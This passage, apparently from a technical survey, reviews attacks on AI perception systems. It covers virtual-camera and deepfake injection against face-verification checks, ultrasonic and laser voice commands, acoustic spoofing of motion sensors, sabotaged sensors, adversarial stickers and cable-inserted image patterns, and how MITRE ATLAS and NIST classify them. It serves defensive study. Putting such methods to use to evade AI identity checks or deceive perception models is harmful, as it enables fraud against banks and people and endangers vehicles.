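In the clearest criminal case in ATLAS, two people in China passed the face-recognition check of the Shanghai government's tax system as other people, starting in 2018. They bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking. A virtual camera app on customised phones fed the videos to the check. Once in the system, they sent invoices from a shell company to supposed clients and collected 77 million dollars. In ISO/IEC's terms, the method was a false capture component and the instrument was a prepared, modified sample.

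A security team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reported the case, which MITRE classifies as an incident. The sum covers the whole invoice fraud, so it does not show how much a single false face is worth. Still, the case shows that criminals were profiting from injection years before live face swaps were widely available.

Wang and colleagues recorded black-market prices for what such a fraud requires. Photographs of an identity document with good headshots cost 5 dollars, software and lessons for animating a face cost 300, and a specially prepared phone cost 250. The total of 555 dollars is well below the 3,000 or more that Busch gives for a custom silicone mask. The difference grows with each victim, because the fraudster can reuse the phone and the software but needs a new mask for every face. The black-market prices are what sellers asked, and buyers may not have got what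 they paid for.

In another case in the catalogue, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, and he wore the matching wig in each selfie. ID.me, which verified claimants for the state, matched the selfies to the licences. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid out at least 3.4 million dollars. The man needed neither a deepfake nor a virtual camera, because he showed his own living face and falsified the document instead.

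A red team (a group that attacks systems to test them) at the vendor iProov carried out the mobile exercise that contradicts ISO/IEC's annex. MITRE dates the exercise to October 2024. The team made live face-swapped video from a victim's pictures and used the virtual camera app to get it past a financial service's face recognition and both passive and active liveness checks. iProov (2025) announced the publication as confirmation of a critical vulnerability in remote identity checks. iProov sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, one documented success proves that the attack is possible on such a phone, whoever carried it out. MITRE doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many services were tried, so a success rate can't be calculated from its account.

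MITRE's evidence is thinner for a deepfake tool that Cato Networks' researchers found on sale to criminals in October 2024. The tool produces forged identity documents and matching deepfake selfie videos, and replaces the camera feed with the video, so the attacker supplies both sides of the comparison. MITRE files the case as an incident but introduces it as a description of how a criminal could use the tool. The case is good evidence of a market for such tools, but MITRE does not identify any account opened with this one.

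### How common is injection?

Vendors are the main source of figures on injection attacks. The World Economic Forum and Carta both cite iProov's figure of a 783% increase for 2024. The Forum also cites an 88% increase in 2025 from Jumio, another identity-verification company. In Biometric Update's *Video injection attacks*, a co-founder of the vendor ID R&D writes that injection attacks are five times more common than presentation attacks and have risen by 149% on mobile platforms.

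A vendor normally counts the attempts that its own software notices among its own customers. If there are *A* attempts and the software notices a share *d* of them, the vendor's count is

*C* = *d* × *A*

A 783% increase multiplies *C* by 8.83. If an improved detector had raised *d* from 20% to 80% in the same year, the number of attempts would have grown only about 2.2 times. New customers would also raise the count, as would a single fraudster running a program that retries all night. The count also excludes attacks that the software missed, which are the ones that cost the bank money.

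Comparing injection with presentation attacks is harder still, because the software may detect a much larger share of one than of the other. Other sources do not support the claim that injection is five times as common. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that physical presentation attacks were the most prevalent. In 2026 the World Economic Forum expected injection to grow but warned that slow adoption of active liveness checks could prolong "the dominance of presentation attacks". The balance probably differs between services, since injecting into a website opened on a computer is easier than injecting into a well-protected phone app.

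iProov (2023) argues that injection is the greater danger because it is unlimited in scale, whereas attackers can deploy only one presentation attack at a time. There is something to this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten masks has about a 5% chance of getting through at least once, and a program that makes a thousand attempts has a chance of more than 99%. In practice, attempts are seldom independent. A detector that rejects a video once will probably reject it again, and a bank may notice a thousand applications from one device. The attacker also needs new identities and documents, and the World Economic Forum describes fraudsters changing devices and network addresses to stop a bank from linking their accounts. Automation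 clearly makes a low success rate more profitable, but it doesn't make attempts unlimited.

None of these figures comes from the police, a regulator or a financial-intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. ISO/IEC cites government agencies in France, Germany and Spain, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, only for recognising that injection is feasible. Official counts would also be incomplete, because police may record a fraud without recording how the false picture entered the system, and a bank that accepted an injected video may never find out.

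A count of blocked attempts leaves out the attacks that succeeded. To estimate how common those are, a bank could take a random sample of the sessions it accepted and investigate them by independent means, such as contacting the people whose identities appear in them. If it found no injected video among 1,000 sessions, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%, provided that the investigation would have exposed any that were there.

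## Signals that make a sensor report what is not there

An injected video replaces what a camera recorded, but an attacker can also make the sensor itself produce false output. For example, an attacker in the building opposite could aim a laser at a smart speaker's microphone and vary the beam's brightness to follow a recording of a spoken command. The microphone would turn the changes in brightness into the electrical signal that a voice would have produced. The speaker's log would then show a spoken command to open the garage door, even though the room was empty and silent, nobody had touched the speaker, and its connection to the manufacturer's servers was intact.

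Both assumptions a bank makes about a selfie would hold in this case. The scene is what it seems to be, a quiet room, and the data comes from the right sensor at the right time. The attack breaks a third assumption, that the sensor's output corresponds to the quantity it is supposed to measure. It is a poor fit for the biometric standards' definition of injection, in which the attacker replaces the sample that the capture device took, because here the device itself took the false sample.

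Researchers nevertheless call this signal injection, because the attacker puts a signal into the sensor. In the biometric standards, injection means inserting data at a point after the sensor. The word therefore covers attacks made both before and after the reading becomes digital.

### The flame and the radio wave

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, proposed a common name and definition for attacks that researchers had been describing with several terms. In an out-of-band signal injection attack, the attacker manipulates an interface not intended for communication, causing a mismatch between a physical property and its digital version. The definition also covers actuators, such as motors, which turn data into movement, but most published attacks target sensors.

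Radio waves that alter a microphone's output meet the definition, because the wiring picks them up as an aerial would and the recording then contains sound that was never in the air. A flame held to a thermometer does not meet it, because the thermometer's tip is hot and the high reading is true. In the same way, a camera pointed at a mask accurately records a mask. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, make the same distinction for a pressure sensor. They exclude an attacker who changes the pressure in the room by switching the ventilation on or off, and count only attacks that act directly on the sensor, for example on the thin diaphragm that bends under pressure.

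The line between the two kinds of attack depends on what the sensor is meant to measure. With the flame present, the thermometer's reading is accurate if it is meant to measure the temperature at its tip, but far off if it is meant to measure the temperature of the room. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen avoid the problem by taking the property at the sensor as given and asking only whether the reading agrees with it.

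They also leave out forged digital messages, such as a false radio report of a car's tyre pressure, because cryptography can protect a digital link. A digital signature can prove that a number came from a particular chip and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot prove that the measurement was correct. Building the sensor and the converter into one chip does not solve this. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that sound has worked against motion sensors of that kind.

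### Intended and unintended responses

The most systematic account of why these attacks work is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) for the NDSS 2026 security conference. They call a sensor's intended function its in-band mapping, written *y* = *f*(*x*). For a microphone, *x* is audible sound and *y* is the recording. Any other way for the physical world to affect the output is an out-of-band mapping, and they distinguish two kinds.

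In an out-of-range mapping, the signal is of the right physical kind but has the wrong strength or frequency. Microphones are designed for sound between about 20 and 20,000 cycles per second, but they also respond to ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. A bright enough light drives a camera's cells to their maximum, and the camera then reports white whatever the scene contains. This hides the scene but doesn't let the attacker choose what the camera reports instead.

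In a cross-field mapping, the attacker uses a kind of signal the sensor isn't designed to measure, such as light that reaches a microphone or sound that shakes a motion sensor. Xiao and colleagues list seven kinds of signal (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and map the possible conversions between them in a seven-by-seven grid. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of conversions leads from the attacker's signal to an electrical one. When a laser is aimed at a microphone, according to Xiao and colleagues, light is converted to heat, heat to movement, and movement to electricity. Researchers can also use the grid to find gaps. For example, amplifiers drift as they warm up, but Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that exploits heat directly.

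Some researchers use "band" to mean a range of frequencies, while others use it to mean an intended route. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues showed that radio signals could induce false readings in the leads of implantable heart devices, from up to 1.67 metres away in open air but less than 10 centimetres in salt water, which approximates the body. The signals used the same frequencies as the devices. Barua and Al Faruque therefore classify the attack as in-band, while Giechaskiel and Rasmussen call it out-of-band because the leads should respond only to tissue they touch. The second meaning is more useful for security because the weakness is the unintended route, which would remain at any frequency the leads picked up.

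### How an inaudible sound becomes a voice command

It may seem odd that a microphone can turn ultrasound into speech. If its response were perfectly proportional, it could not, because a proportional device only ever puts out the frequencies that went in. Real microphones are slightly off. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output for an incoming sound *s* as

*y* = *As* + *Bs*²

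where *A* is the ordinary gain and *B* measures the unwanted squared part. Suppose the attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone and varies its loudness to follow a recorded command *m*(*t*):

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(*ωt*)

Nobody in the room hears this, because all of its energy lies close to the ultrasonic frequency *ω*. Since cos²(*ωt*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*ωt*), the squared part of the output is

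*Bs*² = *B*/2 + *B m*(*t*) + (*B*/2) *m*(*t*)² + (*B*/2)(1 + *m*(*t*))² cos(2*ωt*)

The last term lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, and the proportional part *As* lies around the ultrasonic frequency. The device filters out both before it digitises the signal. The constant *B*/2 makes no sound. This leaves *B m*(*t*), the spoken command at its original, audible frequencies, and some distortion from *m*(*t*)². The distortion can be mild. If *m* is a pure tone of amplitude *a*, the squared term adds a tone one octave higher that is *a*/4 times as strong, or a tenth as strong for *a* = 0.4.

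The filter cannot prevent this because it comes after the squaring. By the time the signal reaches it, the false speech occupies the same frequencies as real speech.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect on two types of microphone, where a tone carried by ultrasound reappeared at its original pitch. They then tested speech, using a standard measure of distortion on which speech recognition usually tolerates values below 8. A phone's recording of the word "Hey" scored 3.1 when they played it normally and 7.6 when ultrasound carried it, so the word was noticeably distorted but still usable.

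### Voice commands by ultrasound and by laser

Zhang and colleagues then tested 16 kinds of device, including phones, an Amazon Echo and a car, with seven speech-recognition systems. They counted an attempt as a success only if the recognised text matched the command exactly. Every device responded in some way, but the greatest working distance ranged from 2 centimetres for one iPhone to 175 centimetres for an older one, and was mostly under 40 centimetres. Song and Mittal achieved somewhat longer ranges in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), with success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres.

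Turning up the volume extends the range but also lets people in the room hear the command. Loudspeakers have a squared term too, as does the air at high sound levels, so a powerful ultrasonic signal turns partly into audible speech before it reaches the microphone. Later experimenters instead spread the signal over arrays of small speakers. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, one group reached 7.6 metres this way and Zhang's group reached 19.8 metres.

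Light avoids the problem because it makes no sound on the way. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) tested 17 voice-controlled products and counted a product as vulnerable only if it recognised four different commands, each three times in a row. All the products proved vulnerable at close range with precise aiming, although one of the two voice assistants on a Facebook device was tested on only three commands because it could not understand the fourth. Two smart speakers still obeyed a laser at the American legal limit for pointers from 110 metres away, the length of the longest corridor the researchers could safely use. The researchers also sent commands between buildings and through closed windows.

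Phones and tablets were harder targets. Even with a laser well above the legal limit for pointers, the range was between 5 and 20 metres. These devices also check the user's voice by default, whereas most of the smart speakers accepted a command in any voice. The researchers had trained each phone and tablet on the voice they used for the attack, so these ranges apply to an attacker who already has a good imitation of the owner's voice.

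Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone to find out why it responds to light, and aimed a fine beam at its parts. The strongest signal came from the amplifier chip, where light generates a current much as it does in a solar cell. Covering the chip with opaque resin eliminated that signal, but light on the diaphragm still produced one, probably by making the diaphragm vibrate. A manufacturer who shields only the chip would therefore leave the microphone vulnerable to light on the diaphragm.

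### Sound that registers as movement

An accelerometer, the sensor that tells a phone which way up it is and a fitness band how many steps its wearer has taken, contains a tiny mass *m* on springs of stiffness *k*. When the device speeds up, the mass lags behind by a distance *d*, and the sensor infers the acceleration from

*a* = −*kd*/*m*

Sound can also push the mass, especially at its resonant frequency, the rate at which it naturally vibrates. The sensor correctly measures this real displacement, but the inference that the whole device is accelerating is wrong.

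Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, tried this on 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers, with a loud speaker 10 centimetres away. The sound should do no harm, because a filter is supposed to remove such fast vibrations before the sensor digitises them. In 15 of the models enough got through to make the readings fluctuate. An attacker can turn the fluctuation into a steady false value by exploiting the way the converter samples the signal at regular intervals. If the vibration completes exactly *N* cycles between one sample and the next, sample number *n* reads

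cos(2π*Nn* + *φ*) = cos *φ*

which is the same every time, for the same reason that a wheel on film can appear to stand still. This control usually lasted only a second or two on digital sensors, whose sampling is slightly irregular, and up to about 30 seconds on some others.

In 13 models the vibration overloaded the amplifier. An overloaded amplifier cuts off the peaks of a wave, and if it cuts more from one side than the other, the average shifts away from zero. Filters of this type can't remove a constant shift, so the attacker could control the output indefinitely. Trippel and colleagues demonstrated this by making the output of motionless sensors trace out "WALNUT". They also used a five-dollar speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit's count, and steered a toy car by playing a doctored music file on the phone whose movements controlled the car.

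An attack that works on a sensor chip in the laboratory may not work on a product that contains the chip. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) observed that few attacks had achieved effective control over motion sensors inside real systems, partly because earlier methods ignored the drift in sampling rates. Using methods that accounted for this drift, they controlled gyroscopes, which measure rotation, in phones, scooters and virtual-reality headsets from up to 7.8 metres away and for minutes at a time. They could only disrupt the readings of accelerometers in such products, not control them.

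### How practical the attacks are

In 2020 Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that nobody had openly carried out an out-of-band attack outside a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues warn that attackers in research papers tend to have favourable conditions, which can exaggerate the danger. They rate each published attack by its range, how much the attacker must know about the sensor, what the equipment costs and whether a person could carry it.

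Ultrasonic commands do fairly well by these measures. The squared term is common to microphones, so the attacker needs little knowledge of the particular model, and some of the equipment is cheap and handheld. But increasing the range makes the equipment less portable. To attack a motion sensor, the attacker must know its resonant frequency, and the amplifiers are often bulky. Lasers have the longest range, but keeping a beam on a microphone port from far away usually requires a tripod and always requires a clear view. Sugawara and colleagues also mounted their target on a tripod.

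Radio attacks look the least practical, even though radio normally travels far. Most have worked only at short range, with expensive and bulky equipment. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite one pair of researchers who needed 40 watts to send a voice command to a phone 2 metres away and 200 watts at 4 metres, because the wiring inside a phone makes a very poor aerial.

A false reading does not always cause a wrong action. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers ignore most rapid fluctuations in their motion sensors, and that it is hard to get ultrasonic commands past good speaker verification. Small, steady errors can do more harm. A drone calculates its heading by adding up the rotation its gyroscope reports, so a false reading of 2 degrees per second puts the heading off by 60 degrees after 30 seconds, unless another sensor corrects it.

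### Three channels, and the LiDAR exception

An older classification, which Shin and colleagues used in papers from 2016 and 2017, sorts attacks by where and how the signal gets in. A regular-channel attack uses the type of physical quantity that the sensor measures. A side-channel attack reaches the sensor through some other type. A transmission-channel attack targets the connection between the sensor and the electronics that read it.

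Giechaskiel and Rasmussen reject this scheme for three reasons. They say its categories generally just follow the medium, with light in the regular channel, radio in the transmission channel and sound in the side channel. Regular-channel attacks are usually in-band, so they fall outside their subject. And security engineers already use "side channel" to mean the leakage of secrets through a device's heat, radio noise or power consumption.

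The objection about the medium is the weakest, because the medium only loosely matches the channel. Ultrasound aimed at a microphone is acoustic but belongs in the regular channel, while a laser aimed at one is optical but belongs in the side channel. The objection about in-band attacks is stronger, because the regular channel includes both an inaudible ultrasonic command and a recording played aloud. The table applies each set of definitions to the same six attacks.

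| Attack | Three-channel split | Giechaskiel and Rasmussen | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded command played aloud to a microphone | Regular channel | Excluded | In-band |
| Ultrasonic command to a microphone | Regular channel | Out-of-band | Out-of-range |
| Laser command to a microphone | Side channel | Out-of-band | Cross-field |
| Sound against an accelerometer | Side channel | Out-of-band | Cross-field |
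| Radio waves entering through a microphone's wiring | Transmission channel | Out-of-band | Cross-field |
| False return pulses sent to a LiDAR | Regular channel | Excluded | In-band |

These attacks are also called "transduction attacks", after the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. Fu and Xu coined the term for attacks that exploit the physics of a sensor, and Barua and Al Faruque also use it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen prefer their own term, partly because "transduction attack" does not suggest that an attack may enter through the wire behind the transducer.

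The exclusion of LiDAR is the most debatable part of their scheme. A LiDAR, which many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, sends out pulses of light and times their return, as depth cameras do with a face. An attacker can send back false pulses. If the nearest wall is 30 metres away, its reflection takes 200 billionths of a second to return. A false pulse that arrives after 100 billionths makes the LiDAR report an object 15 metres away, even though the road there is empty.

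Giechaskiel and Rasmussen do not class this LiDAR attack as out-of-band, even though it makes the sensor produce a false reading, because a LiDAR is supposed to receive light from outside. The attacker exploits no flaw in the hardware and only has to get light to the sensor before the true reflection arrives. They do class as out-of-band an attack on an infusion pump that counts drops of medicine with an infrared beam. Researchers fooled the pump with an infrared laser from up to 12 metres away. The laser used the right kind of light, but the drop counter does not need light from outside, and the manufacturer could have enclosed it.

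This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the survey's statement elsewhere that its terminology rests on the outcome of an attack and not on the method. By outcome alone, a phantom object on the road is as much a mismatch as a phantom voice in a living room. The exclusion is still reasonable in practice, because a manufacturer can shield a drop counter or filter ultrasound out of a microphone, but a LiDAR that blocked all incoming light of its own colour would no longer work.

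### Sensors altered before sale

All these attacks depend on flaws that happen to exist, and many sensors are resistant. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if someone plants a flaw deliberately. They suppose that a dishonest designer, factory or repairer makes a small change to a sensor's analogue circuitry before the sensor goes into use. The sensor then behaves normally until an attacker sends it a particular sound, light or radio signal. The attacker needs no access to the software of the device that contains the sensor.

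They built two classes of alteration. In one, a few added components force the output to a false value when they detect a preset combination of features in the sensor's signal, such as a certain strength that lasts for several seconds. In the other, the saboteur exaggerates a kind of flaw that sensors already have, with no trigger involved. Making a microphone's response less proportional, for example, can allow an attack to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

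Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors that work on six different physical principles. In 50 attempts on each, the trigger worked between 82% and 100% of the time. It often achieved things that the same signal could not do to an unaltered sensor:

- An ultrasonic signal that silenced an ordinary microphone at half a metre silenced the altered one at 5.1 metres.
- Radio waves could push a temperature reading down by 2.2 °C or up by 5.6 °C. After the researchers lengthened one wire, the shifts grew to 11.6 °C down and 27.1 °C up.
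- In a driving simulation with a real brake-pressure sensor, the altered sensor reported no pressure when the attacker triggered it, and the simulated car hit an obstacle.

The evidence that such sensors would go unnoticed is weaker. Without the trigger, the altered sensors' readings were more than 97% similar to those of normal ones, which is within the error that many commercial sensors allow. None of them activated by accident, but the longest test lasted only 72 hours. That result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to about one accidental activation a day, and a sensor in a car or a factory may run for years. One altered tilt sensor's power consumption also differed from the original's by 16.5%, though the researchers argue that normal use causes swings of similar size. Most of the alterations were prototypes on separate circuit boards, which any inspector would see.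 The researchers built one miniature version, about 6 by 2 millimetres, into a microphone module, but did not test whether a manufacturer's inspection would catch it.

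## How AI security sorts the same attacks

An attacker may deceive the model that interprets a sensor's data even when the sensor works properly and nobody touches the data. AI security researchers study this weakness, and their best-known attack is the adversarial example, an altered input that makes a model give the wrong output. The example is digital if the attacker changes the data the model receives, and physical if the attacker changes something that a camera or microphone then records.

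*FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, describes both versions. In a digital attack, someone alters a picture of a face too slightly for a person to notice. In what the paper calls a physically realizable attack, the attacker alters an object, such as glasses frames, that a camera films along with the face.

This division resembles the one between injection and presentation attacks but does not match it exactly, because many models accept files by design. Someone who uploads an altered photograph to a picture-sharing site has not bypassed a sensor, because the site does not rely on one. A digital adversarial example is an injection attack only where the system relies on a sensor, as a bank's app relies on the phone's camera.

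### What printing and photographing destroy

Call the original picture *x* and the attacker's change *δ*. In a digital attack the model receives

*x* + *δ*

exactly as the attacker calculated it. In a physical attack it receives

*T*(*x* + *δ*)

where *T* stands for everything that happens on the way, including the printer, the paper, the distance, the angle, the light, the lens and the image chip. The attacker can only guess at *T*, which changes whenever the camera moves.

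In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed. They altered pictures to mislead an image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the same classifier. They did nothing to help the alterations survive this process.

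The researchers measured the destruction rate, which is the share of altered pictures that the classifier labelled correctly again after they were printed and photographed. It counts only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. On randomly chosen pictures, the rate ranged from 12.5% to 90.3%, depending on how the researchers calculated the changes. The table shows four of their twelve combinations. The limit is the most that any pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the middle three columns show how often the classifier was right.

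| How the researchers made the change | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed | Unaltered, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step, limit 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps, limit 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label, limit 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label, limit 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

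The crudest attack in the table was the weakest as a file but the strongest when printed and photographed. The most refined attacks nearly always worked as files, but in the last row, printing and photographing removed almost all of their effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks made in small steps rely on subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. A further test on 1,000 pictures supports this. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made in small steps.

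They also tried choosing only pictures on which the attack had fooled the classifier with high confidence. For the attacks made in small steps, a smaller share of these usually survived the camera. The rate in the second row rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. An attacker who tests attacks as files and keeps the most convincing results may therefore be choosing the ones least likely to survive a camera.

Each experiment used 102 pictures, but the destruction rate is calculated from only the few dozen whose classification the attack changed from right to wrong. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the difference between 12.5% and 90.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

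Someone who injects an adversarial example doesn't have to print or photograph it, so they can use faint changes that would not survive on paper. But the bank's app may still shrink and compress each frame before sending it, and the JPEG result suggests that this alone could spoil those changes.

### Glasses, road signs and moving cars

Later researchers designed their changes to still work when captured by a camera. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) explain that their earlier work on glasses assumed the attacker could alter physical objects in the picture but not the picture itself. Someone wearing the printed frames could avoid recognition or pass for someone else. The pattern is visible and can change pixels a great deal, but it covers only the frames, which people expect to see on a face.

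*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the glasses worked in photographs taken head-on from a single viewpoint, and makes a similar criticism of Kurakin's prints. This seriously limits an attack on a street camera, but it matters less in remote identity proofing, where the app asks the customer to look straight into a phone at arm's length.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* proposes a more general solution, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for one change that works on average over many versions of *T*, such as different angles and distances, and accepts less success on any one view in exchange.

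The best-known test outdoors used road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list what an attack on a sign has to withstand:

- The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches, and so may the light and the weather.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background.
- The change must be large enough for the camera to register.
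- Printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. A classifier they had trained on American signs labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they checked. Similar stickers succeeded against a second classifier in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

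Eykholt and colleagues did not report how often the same changes would have succeeded as digital files, so these figures do not show how much less effective the attack was in physical form. In the main tests, the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign lined up with the pictures they had used to design the stickers. With a partly random crop, the share of pictures read as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, on average. The classifiers still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, so the attack remained dangerous but gave the attacker less control over which sign the classifier reported.

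A classifier that receives a cropped image of a sign also has an easier task than a car, which must first find the sign in the scene using software called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in the title, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked against a detector. Other researchers developed another such attack, called ShapeShifter.

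More recent evidence comes from commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented by Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on a large scale. Some succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they did not carry over well to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. The paper attributes part of this to memory in the cars' systems. Once a car has recognised a sign, it may store that detection until it has passed the sign.

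A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a car checks 20 frames as it approaches, that the stickers work in 84.8% of them, that the car reads the sign correctly in the rest, and that the frames are independent. If the car takes a majority vote, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, the stickers win more than 99.9% of the time. If a single correct reading is enough, the car recognises the stop sign with probability

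1 − 0.848^20 ≈ 96%

Real frames are not independent, since a car that misreads one will probably misread the next, and it may read some of the remaining frames as a different wrong sign. Still, an attack with the same success rate per frame can be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the car uses its readings. The car's memory would instead help an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one misread frame might be enough.

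### An altered picture on the camera's cable

An attacker can also create an adversarial example after the camera has taken the picture. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) placed a small device between a USB camera and the computer that detected objects in its pictures. The device added a fixed pattern to each picture before passing it on, and it appeared to the computer as an ordinary camera.

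They present this as avoiding the drawbacks of both older approaches. A digital attacker normally needs access to the computer that runs the model, which is hard to get in somebody else's car. A physical attacker needs no such access, but a printed pattern works only from some angles, and changing it means printing another. On the cable, the attacker alters pixel values directly, so the viewing angle does not distort the pattern. The attacker can also replace the pattern at any time without breaking into the operating system.

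Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 30 seconds of video from each of seven maps in a driving simulator, with different weather and times of day. They calculated one pattern from the first map and added it to every frame of all seven. The detector then reported an average of 346 objects per frame on the first map and between 25 and 100 on the others. An earlier method, under the same limit on the pattern's strength, produced averages between about 1 and 3. On every map, at most 11% of the detector's results matched those for the unaltered video.

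These numbers are good evidence that the pattern works once it is in the pictures. The frames came from a simulator, so the numbers don't measure how often the device would succeed on a moving car. The attacker would also need access to the cable. Getting this kind of access is a large obstacle with a stranger's car, but hardly an obstacle for someone attacking a bank with his own phone or computer. The researchers also mention that a dishonest manufacturer could build the alteration into the camera.

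In the terms of the biometric injection standards, the device on the cable is the injection method and the altered picture is the attack instrument. The attack therefore fits both classifications, as an adversarial example because of the picture's effect on the model and as an injection because of how the picture reaches the model.

The same combination can occur further along the path. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who intercepts and alters pictures as people upload them to the internet. Unlike the fraudster who controls his own phone, this attacker is an outsider, and the user is honest. Encryption between the user's device and the server would be a natural defence.

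Xu and colleagues separate the two routes more consistently than most work on adversarial examples. They classify adversarial noise as injection but discuss printed adversarial patterns among capture-side threats. They also note that attackers usually have to work out the digital version before the physical one. A bank that sees experiments with altered files may therefore be seeing preparation for an attack in front of the camera.

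### What MITRE's catalogue records

MITRE organises its ATLAS catalogue by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The tactic closest to this subject is AI Model Access. In the July 2026 release, it covers everything from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where someone collects its data. Several techniques describe such access:

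- AI Model Inference API Access means sending inputs to the model through an interface that its operator provides for software.
- AI-Enabled Product or Service means reaching the model through a product that contains it, such as a bank's app.
- Full AI Model Access means having the model itself, including its parameters.
- Physical Environment Access, numbered AML.T0041, means influencing the model through the place where its data originates.

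MITRE's entry for Physical Environment Access can describe a presentation attack, an out-of-band signal or an injection. The name suggests attacks through the sensor, and MITRE contrasts the category with purely digital attacks, but the definition also includes the phrase "modifying the data in the collection process". Stickers on a road sign (a presentation attack) fit that phrase loosely, a laser that makes a microphone register speech (an out-of-band signal) fits it better, and the device on the camera's cable (an injection) fits it best.

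A related entry, Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), covers objects the attacker buys or makes. Some, such as disguises, decoys, and adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts, mislead the model while the sensor keeps working. Others, such as laser pointers and light bulbs, disrupt the sensor. Protecting a camera requires different measures for each kind, because better training might teach a model to ignore a patterned T-shirt but could not recover a scene that a laser had washed out.

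MITRE labels each technique by maturity. Both physical entries are labelled "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized", which is for techniques that criminals have used in real incidents. This is a little odd, because the catalogue also includes the case of a man who wore wigs to claim unemployment benefit under other people's names, and it lists disguises among its examples of physical countermeasures.

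No access technique in the list above specifically covers replacing a camera, but a reader can describe such a case by combining entries. In the Shanghai tax fraud, criminals used a virtual camera to feed videos to a face check. Their customised phones fit Consumer Hardware, the tax system fits AI-Enabled Product or Service, and the result fits Evade AI Model and then Financial Harm. If they had instead shown the same videos to a working camera on a second screen, all of these entries could still apply, and only the description of the tools would differ.

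This makes the catalogue less useful for choosing defences. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures that links attacks to defences through the digital artefacts both involve, such as files and processes. The D3FEND entries for the two physical techniques, *Physical Environment Access* and *Physical Countermeasures*, have no artefacts, so D3FEND infers no defences for either. A sticker on a sign is not a file or a process, so this method cannot link it to a defence. Replacing a camera in software does involve files and processes, which suggests that a separate entry for it would have obvious links to defences.

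### What NIST's taxonomy records

The American counterpart is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the standards agency NIST. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, separately from generative AI, which produces text or pictures. For predictive systems such as face recognition, it sorts attacks by the stage where they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

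An attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results, or to extract private information. Someone who impersonates a bank's customer wants the system to produce a wrong result, which NIST calls an integrity violation. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between.

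NIST lists six capabilities:

| Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change examples from which the model learns |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters |
| Testing data control | Change the inputs of a model in use |
| Label limit | Work without control over the labels of training examples |
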